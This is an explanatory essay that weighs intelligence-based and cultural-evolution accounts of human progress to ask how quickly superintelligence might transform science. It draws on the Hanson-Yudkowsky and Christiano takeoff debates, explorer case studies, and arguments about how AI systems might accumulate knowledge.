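# Could superintelligence transform science quickly? The case from intelligence and the case from cultural evolution

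## The question and the two accounts of human progress

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, including science. Researchers disagree about how much it would speed up discovery. Some expect it to get through a century of science in years or less, because they think the limits of human reasoning have held progress back so far. Others see science as a slow, shared process in which people inherit an enormous stock of knowledge, add a little and pass it on. In their view, a mind far better than ours would be one more contributor and would still have to wait for the rest of the process. Much of this dispute depends on an older question about how humans came to know and do so much.

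### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), as a machine that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" at every important kind of thinking. Bostrom compares the machine with individual brains. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a much higher bar. Their system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

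The difference between these definitions matters if the knowledge that counts is held by a research community rather than by any one person. In that case, a machine could outperform every living scientist and still fall short of what a whole field does. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would outdo a whole field. DeepMind's definition requires it to, so the only questions left are whether and when anyone can build such a machine.

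The statistician I. J. Good (1966) made the best-known argument that superintelligence would arrive fast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The term "intelligence explosion" now means rapid growth in AI ability that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

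The weak point of Good's argument is the size of each step. A better designer may face a harder design problem, since its predecessors have already found the easy improvements, and if the difficulty grows faster than the skill, the process stalls. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea lack adequate support. Good's argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It is about machines designing machines, and extending it to chemistry or medicine would take a further argument.

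### Cultural evolution and the collective brain

The rival account of human progress comes from anthropology, psychology and evolutionary biology. This literature uses "culture" in a broad sense. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who define it as information that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others through teaching, imitation and similar means. Culture in this sense includes practical knowledge, such as a recipe for arrow poison, as well as poems.

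Social learning is learning from others. Individual learning, which biologists often call "asocial learning", is working things out for oneself through trial and reasoning. In practice people mix the two, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out. An apprentice carpenter, for example, watches the master and then practises, learning from mistakes.

Cultural evolution is change in a population's knowledge and practices as people vary, copy and select them. Nothing in that definition requires improvement. First names come in and go out of fashion without getting any better. Cumulative culture is the special case in which knowledge builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone, and Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give four conditions for the build-up:

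1. Someone changes a behaviour or a product, typically through individual learning.
2. Others pick up the change through social learning.
3. The new version works better by some measure.
4. The first three steps repeat, so that improvements pile up over time.

Many animals meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat then improves on the practice. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns one way and does not slip back. People also go beyond the four conditions by combining ideas from separate lines of work and putting old solutions to new uses. For example, shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges that were first used on the doors of castles and cathedrals.

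*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even objects as simple as the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a succession of poorer versions before one design became dominant. For a paper clip, making the wire is also much harder than bending it. No one, however clever, could start with no inherited knowledge and, in one lifetime, discover that certain rocks yield iron, work out how to build a furnace hot enough to extract it, and then learn to make springy steel and draw it into thin, even wire.

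The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna treat a connected population of this kind as the innovator and call it a collective brain. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an innovation doesn't require a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't require a specific neuron. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) say that how innovative such a population is depends on how many people it contains, how well they connect, how well they transmit what they know, and how differently they think.

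Having more people generally helps progress, but more connection between them helps only up to a point. A better idea in its early form usually loses to a worse one that has been refined, so a tightly connected population can rush to a decent solution and stop exploring. One example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. In 1908 Henry Ford's Model T beat it on price and range, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

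### The intelligence view and the culture view

The intelligence view is that individual reasoning ability is the main source of human power, so a large increase in it would transform science quickly. Bostrom argues that humans dominate the planet because of their brains, not special strength or teeth. Every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Brain power can also change. An artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and a machine may have better learning algorithms too, which Bostrom thinks could matter even more than speed. If brain power is the main limit, increasing it enormously would speed up the development of civilisation as a whole.

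Every discovery passed through a mind, but that isn't enough to show that minds are the limit. Every discovery also passed through a society that had already supplied nearly all of the ingredients, and either factor could be necessary without being the scarce one.

On the culture view, accumulated shared knowledge is the main source of human power, and individual ability is one input among several. Henrich and Muthukrishna call the alternative the "myth of the heroic brain". They point out that decades of psychology have found human reasoning full of errors and biases, and that history's great minds held some very bad ideas. Their main evidence is multiple invention. More than one person came up with calculus, with the telephone, and with natural selection, which suggests that the key elements were already circulating and only had to be combined. If discovery generally works this way, a greater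 genius would reach the next result somewhat sooner but then run out of elements to combine.

Multiple invention, in which several people independently make the same discovery, is good evidence that science did not depend on any particular genius. It is weaker evidence that ability hardly matters, because the people who independently invented calculus were not a random sample of those who had access to the ideas it was built on.

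The two views are compatible, and most people in this debate combine them to some degree. On the intelligence side, Bostrom counts peer review, scientific journals and larger populations among the ways to raise humanity's collective intelligence. On the cultural evolution side, Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs produce virtual artefacts on a computer. They found both that human reasoning was important to innovation and that groups made more complex things than any isolated person could in the same time. Genewein and colleagues add a third factor, the division of labour. They argue that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had all the relevant books.

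The two accounts disagree mainly about how much science would speed up if intelligence rose enormously and the other inputs stayed the same. Suppose a research group spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that did the thinking instantly would double the group's pace, but an even more intelligent machine running the same experiments could not increase it further. The waiting would be a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the pace of the whole process. On the cultural evolution account, we should expect many such bottlenecks, because progress depends on the cycle time, which is how long it takes to try, judge and pass on an idea, and reasoning is only part of each cycle.

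The natural reply is that a better thinker would run different experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that if experiments were the constraint, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. That could cut the number of rounds of experiments by a little or by a factor of a hundred, presumably depending on the field.

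A third position accepts the culture view and concludes from it that progress could be fast. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation rather than from upgrades to individual brains. A Sumerian scribe did not understand the economic function of the grain accounts he kept, so the system was, in their sense, smarter than he was. They think the idea of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong, but they still expect an intelligence explosion, produced by billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents. Their short essay reasons from historical analogy and does not estimate how fast progress would be.

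The other two works explain the mechanism more clearly. Bostrom observed that a copy of a machine, unlike a human child, can start with everything its predecessors learned. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that cultural evolution among AI systems would eventually run much faster than ours, because humans have to compress what they know into speech and text, which others then have to interpret. A person can therefore believe both that culture made humans powerful and that AI will transform science quickly, as long as they have a reason to think machines would be good at culture.

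### What "quickly" can mean

People who argue about speed often mean different things by it. They may mean the pace of AI research, the pace of discovery across the sciences, or how soon working technology arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly distinguish an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion, the last being a rapid expansion of factories, robots and power plants.

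The most extreme figures are for AI research, where most of the work happens on computers. Bostrom described a scenario in which a machine improves itself to radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". AISafety.info, an introductory site, notes that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries. A recent forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel falls in between. He expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

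MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant machine reasoning to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and drug development and high-energy particle physics less, because experiments in those fields are slow or expensive. Turning a discovery into a usable technology takes more time. Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* gives the example of a material with remarkable properties in the laboratory. Engineers still have to find out whether they can produce it in quantity, what it costs, how long it lasts and whether it is safe, and then build and test prototypes.

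The most common measure of rapid progress in science and technology is a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. To illustrate it, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. This measure averages over fields, so meeting it might not seem like a transformation to everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a century's worth of progress could arrive with none in medicine if mathematics, computing and similar subjects moved fast enough.

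Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower prediction with the same ratio. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what might happen if everything goes right. According to Techno-Science, his figure was 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

The modest end of the range has no agreed number. Genewein and colleagues describe it as the possibility that advanced AI turns out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Scientific discovery would then speed up somewhat from its present rate, but that rate is an uncertain baseline. Smith (2026) recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* that only a few years ago respected researchers worried that science had slowed and that it took ever more people to sustain a fraction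 of the old pace. A modest boost from AI might only offset that slowdown.

As of December 2026, part of the question is being tested. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has solved since September. In AI research, the evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic's recent acceleration from inside the company and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts this guess with sceptics' evidence of diminishing returns.

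## Arguments from human evolution: did brains or culture make humans powerful?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Their brains have the same basic parts, although a human brain is about three times as large. Humans now run farms, cities and laboratories all over the world, while chimpanzees live in shrinking patches of African forest. People who expect superintelligence to transform science quickly often start from this contrast, which they attribute to human intelligence, but many of those who doubt it attribute the contrast to culture.

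### The argument from apes to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the best-known defender of the argument. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The biological differences between humans and their ape ancestors are small, and evolution produced them in a short time.
2. Humans nevertheless became vastly more powerful than any ape.
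3. The biological differences caused the gain in power by making individuals more intelligent.
4. Human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling, so machines could exceed it by a step at least as large.
5. A step of that size would have the same kind of effect again.
6. So a further gain in intelligence would bring another vast gain in power, including the power to do science.

Almost nobody disputes that humans became vastly more powerful, and the human mind is unlikely to be the best one possible. People mostly disagree about whether smarter individuals caused the increase in power, and whether a pattern from primate evolution also applies to machines.

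One objection is that each improvement in intelligence might be far harder to achieve than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) replies that, according to the fossil record, evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that this is very oversimplified. Fossils show how much time passed, but not how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence, and the difficulty may grow differently for engineers than it did for evolution.

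Yudkowsky describes what could follow using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement leads to.

If *k* is below one, progress fizzles. For example, if an AI invests *w* units of work in improving itself and gets back only log(*w*), then for a million units it gets back about 14, and reinvesting those adds roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If *k* is slightly above one, growth looks like that of the world economy, and if it is well above one, the result is an intelligence explosion.

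Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because humans developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do both. This reasoning also supports much of the culture view, because if human brains have stayed much the same since before farming, the growth in human power since then came from accumulated inventions.

### Hanson's reply

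In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing things over decades or centuries and each invention making others possible.

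Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the tools again, and keep going in private until it can take over most industries. He thought one real person, Douglas Engelbart, had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

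Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved the tools people think with but not the thinking itself. His comment *How is this not a surface analogy?*, from this dispute, objects to treating a computer mouse as the same sort of thing as a bigger prefrontal cortex. People can copy a mouse but cannot install a better cortical algorithm in their own heads. Hanson had argued that farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions because information about them leaked to competitors. Yudkowsky argues that improvements to an AI's mind would not leak to humans in any useful way.

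Whether improvements leak affects who ends up powerful more than how fast discovery goes. Hanson's point about small insights bears directly on the pace, and it applies to minds as well as tools, since a better AI design might also need thousands of modest improvements that someone has to find and test. Engelbart's failure doesn't settle this, because it is a single case and the designers' brains stayed the same.

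A related objection is that "intelligence" can mean either reasoning ability or the ability to get things done. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding says that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. He grants that people might then improve these things more quickly, but thinks physical limits leave less room than we might expect, because most engines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency. This is a good reason to doubt that people could suddenly do much more, but a weaker reason to doubt what they could do over a decade of research, or in medicine, where engine efficiency is hardly the constraint.

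### Explorers who died where other people lived

Proponents of the culture view deny that smarter individuals caused the gain in human power. Three of the leading proponents, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, have used the fate of European explorers as a rough natural experiment. The explorers lacked the knowledge they needed in their new surroundings, so we can see how far their intelligence got them without it.

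Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 with two well-supplied ships to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846, and the surviving crew abandoned them in 1848. All 129 men who entered the Arctic on the ships died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had long lived in the same area, where they built snow houses, sewed clothing from caribou skins and hunted seals at breathing holes in the ice. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903 to 1905. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress in skins and handle sled dogs, and his small crew went on to complete the route.

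Robert Burke and William Wills died even though they found the local food. After crossing Australia from south to north, they ran short of supplies at Cooper Creek in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo for themselves, ate plenty of it and wasted away. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it with a lot of water, and their method probably removed much of the danger. The explorers' companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

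Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows why reasoning alone might not keep people safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* cites Henrich's account of it. Long soaking and toasting make the root edible. Incomplete processing can leave small amounts of cyanide that nobody can taste but that can do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong for years. In such cases, people have to keep to the full practice even if they would conclude from their own reasoning that it could be shortened.

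These cases show that ordinary human intelligence cannot quickly replace generations of local knowledge, even when lives depend on it. They are weaker evidence about what made humans powerful. Writers on this subject naturally pick expeditions that ended badly, and Franklin's men also suffered from illness and were too numerous to live easily off land with so little game. More importantly, the explorers and the locals were all human, so they differed in knowledge but had roughly the same intelligence. Comparing them therefore cannot show what would happen if intelligence rose tenfold and knowledge stayed the same. Survival also required human intelligence, since a chimpanzee would have died on King William Island even with Netsilik teachers.

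Amundsen's success also supports the idea that AI could be fast *because* culture matters. In two winters, his crew learned what they needed from the knowledge the Netsilik had built up over generations. A machine that could read everything humans have written would be in Amundsen's position, not Franklin's. However, access isn't always enough. According to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, Greenland's medieval Norse settlers exchanged objects with the Inuit but never adopted the harpoon. A harpoon is of little use without the rest of the knowledge that goes with it.

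### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues instead that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a term from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains the term as the idea that people adapt to so many environments mainly by thinking. Pinker says people work out cause and effect and use that knowledge to make traps, poisons and tools. A hunter can devise a new trap in an afternoon, but plants and animals need many generations to evolve new defences. Pinker also gives culture a role. He thinks intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because know-how is easy to share and valuable to receive.

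From this point of view, the Netsilik's techniques stored the results of earlier reasoning. Someone had to notice that seals return to the same breathing holes, and someone else had to improve the harpoon. Franklin's men lacked the results of that reasoning, so their failure doesn't show that reasoning was unimportant. Boyd and his colleagues would answer that people often follow techniques without knowing why they work, as with manioc, and that selection among many variants can produce a good technique that nobody reasoned out.

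Both processes surely occur, and we can't determine from the explorer cases how much each contributes. Derex and Boyd found in an experiment that groups produced the most complex virtual artefacts when members could easily learn from one another and belonged to large, partly connected populations. They suggest that a change in how ancestral groups interacted could have triggered the appearance of modern human behaviour. If so, humans became much more powerful without becoming individually more intelligent.

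The two sides also agree that brains and culture reinforced each other. In Henrich's account, useful know-how favoured people with bigger brains, who learned better from others. These people added to the know-how, which then favoured still bigger brains. A letter in the review Inference describes a similar "cultural brain hypothesis", in which animals with larger brains learn more useful behaviour, so more of them survive and their larger groups offer more to learn from. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that primate data fitted the hypothesis's predictions well.

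*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes an approach in which starting this kind of process required only small changes to an ape-like mind's social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. That supports the premise that the biological change was small but undermines the premise that smarter individuals explain human power. The change could have mostly improved people's ability to learn from others, and most of the gain in power could have come from what they then learned.

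### Culture as a threshold already crossed

*Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, a written conversation on the forum LessWrong from September 2021, covers these questions. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that before anyone trains a really powerful AI, someone else will train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky replied that before evolution produces a human, it produces a *Homo erectus*, which is a slightly worse human. He meant that the stage just before a huge change might look unimpressive and end very soon.

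One commenter estimated the time between an AI that could build a *Homo erectus* society and one that could build a human civilisation. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago and life about 3.77 billion years ago. Applying that ratio to the 65 years since the founding of AI research gives around twelve days. Yudkowsky called the calculation a good model of his own view. It assumes that AI research makes the same progress as evolution did, sped up by a constant factor, and it is hard to see why it should.

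A theory like this is also hard to test in advance. Christiano complained in the conversation that it made few predictions anyone could check before the end of the world. They tried to agree on a bet but failed.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued for the culture view in the comments. He noted that civilisation arose around the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, and not when brains improved. He broadly accepted Henrich's theory, although he thought individual humans were smarter than individual chimpanzees. His main claim was that cultural accumulation is a "zero-to-one discontinuity". A species can go for ages without it, but once it can accumulate a little, its power grows enormously. Accumulating slightly faster doesn't bring a second such jump. On this view, an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly better than people would join the human economy, like a brilliant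 professor or an easily copied worker, and would not found a separate civilisation.

*Homo sapiens* had existed for about 300,000 years before civilisation began, which is good evidence that better brains did not directly trigger it. But every other species also lived through the end of the ice age, and none of them took up farming and built cities, so our brains must have been necessary.

The idea of a single threshold is less secure. *The origins of human cumulative culture* lists several mechanisms behind it, including accurate transmission, teaching, specialisation and the recombination of ideas. These could have developed at different times, making the change more gradual than a jump from zero to one. Gains after the threshold can also be large. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill is lost at the first failure. The skill will then last for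 an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. When learners are already accurate, a modest improvement can therefore make a skill last much longer, though this simple calculation covers one skill and not the number of skills a population can hold.

Barnett's conclusion also depends on the words "slightly better". A superintelligence would by definition be much better, and a million copies of a brilliant professor would be an unusual addition to any economy. He agreed that AI might speed up technological development and greatly increase production, but he rejected the idea that a single AI would leap ahead on its own, as humans did when they left other animals behind.

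One commenter replied that a superintelligent AI could still make that leap by building nanobots, microscopic machines that manufacture things atom by atom. The commenter thought the main obstacle was research that needs no new information beyond known physics, and that slightly upgraded versions of existing machines would be enough. For a good enough reasoner, the commenter wrote, making nanobots would be "like a logic brain teaser". If that is right, an AI could skip the slow interaction with other researchers and with nature that is essential according to the culture view.

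Nanobots are a difficult example to rely on here because chemists have not agreed that such machines are possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum 2003) presents a dispute between two prominent figures in nanotechnology over whether devices could position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. Knowing the laws of physics also doesn't always make it possible to calculate their consequences, since the accurate methods for simulating chemical reactions require too much computation for large systems. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a very intelligent AI might infer much more from little data but cannot infer anything from no data. The commenter could answer that humanity has already collected a great deal of data. How much that helps depends on the field and on how much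 it needs new experiments.

One commenter said the argument does not depend on whether humans became powerful through individual reasoning or social learning, because AI need not follow the same path. The commenter cited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had written about a model in which social learning is useful because brain size and lifespan are limited. An AI faces neither constraint in the same form, so it might do better to concentrate on individual learning. But Shah added in the discussion that he expected AI to need social learning in practice, to make use of what humans already know.

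This comment seems right, but it weakens the case for rapid progress as well as the case against it. People who argue from apes to humans also use the past as a guide, since they assume that a second step in intelligence would do what the first one did. Someone who thinks human history is no guide to AI has to argue for fast progress from the properties of machines, such as how quickly they think and how easily people can copy them.

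### Selection for something else

Christiano offered a different explanation of why humans pulled ahead so abruptly. The wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* traces it to a blog post he wrote in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in the forest, which they are good at, and not for the ability to develop technology. Human ancestors came under selection for skills that also helped them build technology, and those skills then improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, always select for useful abilities. Christiano therefore expects a series of increasingly useful systems, rather than systems that stay nearly useless for a long time and then suddenly improve.

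In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. The first was that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along, which Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second was that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable, which he gave 30 per cent. A reader multiplied the two probabilities and concluded that Ngo should be about 85 per cent sure Christiano was wrong. Ngo declined to go that far because he was not confident that the argument depended on those two claims.

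He also weighed three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

- Culture may only become useful once an animal already has good memory and social skills (40 per cent).
- Evolution may have overlooked it, because a new ability to speak is worthless to an individual with nobody to talk to (45 per cent).
- The skills may simply be very complex and take a long time to evolve (15 per cent).

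Only the explanation that evolution overlooked culture fits Christiano's argument well. If culture is useless until an animal has several other abilities, then even a breeder trying to produce a civilised monkey might see little progress for a long time and then a lot at once. Ngo leaned slightly towards this view.

Shah disagreed in the comments, arguing that evolution's failure to produce culture earlier is evidence of what it was selecting for, but very little evidence of how hard culture is to produce. He compared evolution to a physicist who studies abstract algebra late in their career and picks it up fast. The sudden improvement doesn't mean that people naturally learn algebra in a jump, because the physicist had been trying to learn something else. Ngo replied that AI developers can also spend years looking in the wrong place while computing power builds up, and that someone who then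 found the missing idea could make sudden progress.

Christiano's explanation for the human jump seems the most useful one for thinking about AI, because it points to something we can observe. AI companies test their models for reasoning, coding and scientific ability, and train them to improve. But the argument is about whether progress will be smooth, and smooth progress can be very fast. Ngo notes that the progress Christiano expects is still much faster than in any mainstream view. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano thought AI would very likely bring a year of 10 per cent growth in the world economy, compared with the 3 to 4 per cent he considered normal.

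Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed the moment when AI takes over AI research from humans. Christiano claimed that AI would at first improve itself about as fast as humans had been improving it, because if it could have gone much faster, it would have taken over earlier. He believed something similar had happened with hominids, when culture took over from genes as the main source of new abilities. On his view, progress could accelerate enormously after the handover, but it would not leap at the handover itself.

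### The genetic bottleneck

People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden burst of AI ability across many fields at once, often cite human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human abilities grew rapidly because humans escaped a bottleneck that AI training does not have.

An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. In Pope's simplified picture, only genes carry information to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Humans also pass on information through culture. To estimate the effect, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture, that leaves around 100,000 updates per generation, compared with one for the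 genes. By this estimate, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The calculation is crude because it treats one update to a brain as comparable to a whole generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this makes it conservative, because brains probably learn more efficiently from each update. Even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would remain far ahead.

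AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. They often start a new model from scratch, but each generation has used several times more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would save comparatively little. Pope concludes that there is no large store of wasted learning for AI to recover suddenly, and that human evolution therefore gives us no reason to expect a sudden jump.

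He describes two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AI systems could contribute more to AI research than humans do, or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running a rapid cycle of biological experiments and learning from each result. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and he doubts that an AI could become competent in a new field without gathering data from it.

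*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, denies that the bottleneck existed in the form he describes. Animals already pass some learning to their young, as meerkats do, so humans did not go from no transmission to some. It is also unclear how much an animal would have gained by passing on a little more. The reply compares Pope's reasoning to saying that chihuahuas differ from wolves because the chihuahua's ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty and harmlessness. We can always describe a change afterwards as the release of something stored up, but that does not explain why it happened.

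Pope's argument can survive this objection in a weaker form. A large amount of lost learning may have been necessary for the human jump but not sufficient, and AI would still lack it. But Pope's comparison is with how developers *train* AI. If millions of AI systems at work learned useful things and lost them at the end of each task, their situation would be much like the one Pope describes for animals. A good method of keeping and sharing that learning could then produce a jump of the kind he thinks AI developers have already used up.

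## Would AI systems accumulate knowledge better than people do?

People keep more of what they learn than other animals do, but they still lose a lot. A retiring engineer leaves behind some reports and a few people she trained, but takes with her a great deal of judgement that she never wrote down. On the culture view, human power comes from the knowledge that is passed on. A population that kept and shared nearly everything its members learned might advance much faster than ours, even if no member was cleverer than a good scientist.

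### What slows people down

| Limits on human accumulation | What AI systems might do |
|---|---|
| Each person spends decades learning what others already know. | Developers train one system and copy it, skills included. |
| People have to put what they know into words, and other people misunderstand them. | Systems share memory or pass each other their internal data. |
| Experts retire and die. | A saved copy does not age. |
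| Only a handful of people master any one specialty. | Companies run as many copies of an expert as their computers allow. |
| Nobody can think or talk much faster than anyone else. | Faster hardware speeds up both. |

Learning takes a long time even in societies without universities. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich said that male hunters in hunter-gatherer societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties, but the best hunters are 36 to 40 because hunting requires knowing the tracks and habits of many animals. The 18-year-olds still can't catch enough to feed themselves.

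Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, gives the fullest account of how AI could escape these limits. He imagines a company in which AIs do all the work and management. It could copy its best engineer thousands of times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Because it would pay for training only once, it could afford to give every copy the equivalent of a doctorate in each relevant field. A central model would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned, through summaries or through direct changes to its own internal numbers. Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that such firms will work roughly this way. By October 2026 he was predicting that within a couple of years AIs would vastly outnumber people and think much faster than they do (interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?*, 2026).

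Saved schooling is probably the smallest of these gains. Suppose a scientist learns until the age of 25 and then works for 40 years. If she could skip the learning and work for all 65 years, she would get about 60 per cent more done, far short of a century of progress in a decade. The number of copies and the pooling of what they learn could matter much more. When one copy finds something out, a million others could know it the same day, and the company could pick the most productive copy as the starting point for the next million. Patel relies here on historical evidence that larger populations produce more ideas, a relationship that researchers have modelled mathematically and debated.

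In a footnote, he also suggests that AIs might do better to keep talking in something like words, because having to compress a thought can turn a mass of information into an insight. If so, the information lost in speech is partly useful to lose, and AIs that communicated perfectly would miss that benefit.

### Levy's case against the Martian model

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) worked out what the culture view implies for superintelligence. He expects machines much more intelligent than humans to arrive this century. But he thinks people overrate intelligence, and that it could therefore take much longer for our fate to depend on these machines, as the fate of gorillas depends on us.

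Levy calls the usual picture of human success the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by using science to solve one problem after another. His main evidence against it is the lost explorers and Inuit technology. Inuit winter footwear alone consisted of three layers of stockings, each with a different design, and two kinds of boot. He also cites an experiment in which someone raked in sweets with the tines pointing down, so many sweets slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, while children tended to copy what they had seen. Levy thinks this suggests that copying local practice has usually served humans better than working things out.

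If intelligence did not make humans successful, we can't assume that more of it will make machines successful. Levy accepts that it still might. Machines might outcompete humans without having a culture, just as humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly.

An AI might not need a community to correct its mistakes. Scientists tend to look for evidence in favour of their own theories, and science works anyway because their rivals look for evidence against them. Engineers could build a machine that searches equally hard for both. Levy replies that any thinker, whatever its hardware, would still need some mental shortcuts, because there is no limit to what might be relevant to a question. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the price, the weather and the phase of the moon, so a thinker needs a rule for when to stop considering more factors. He adds that committed rivals may explore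 a question more thoroughly than neutral judges would, so removing each individual's bias could make the group perform worse.

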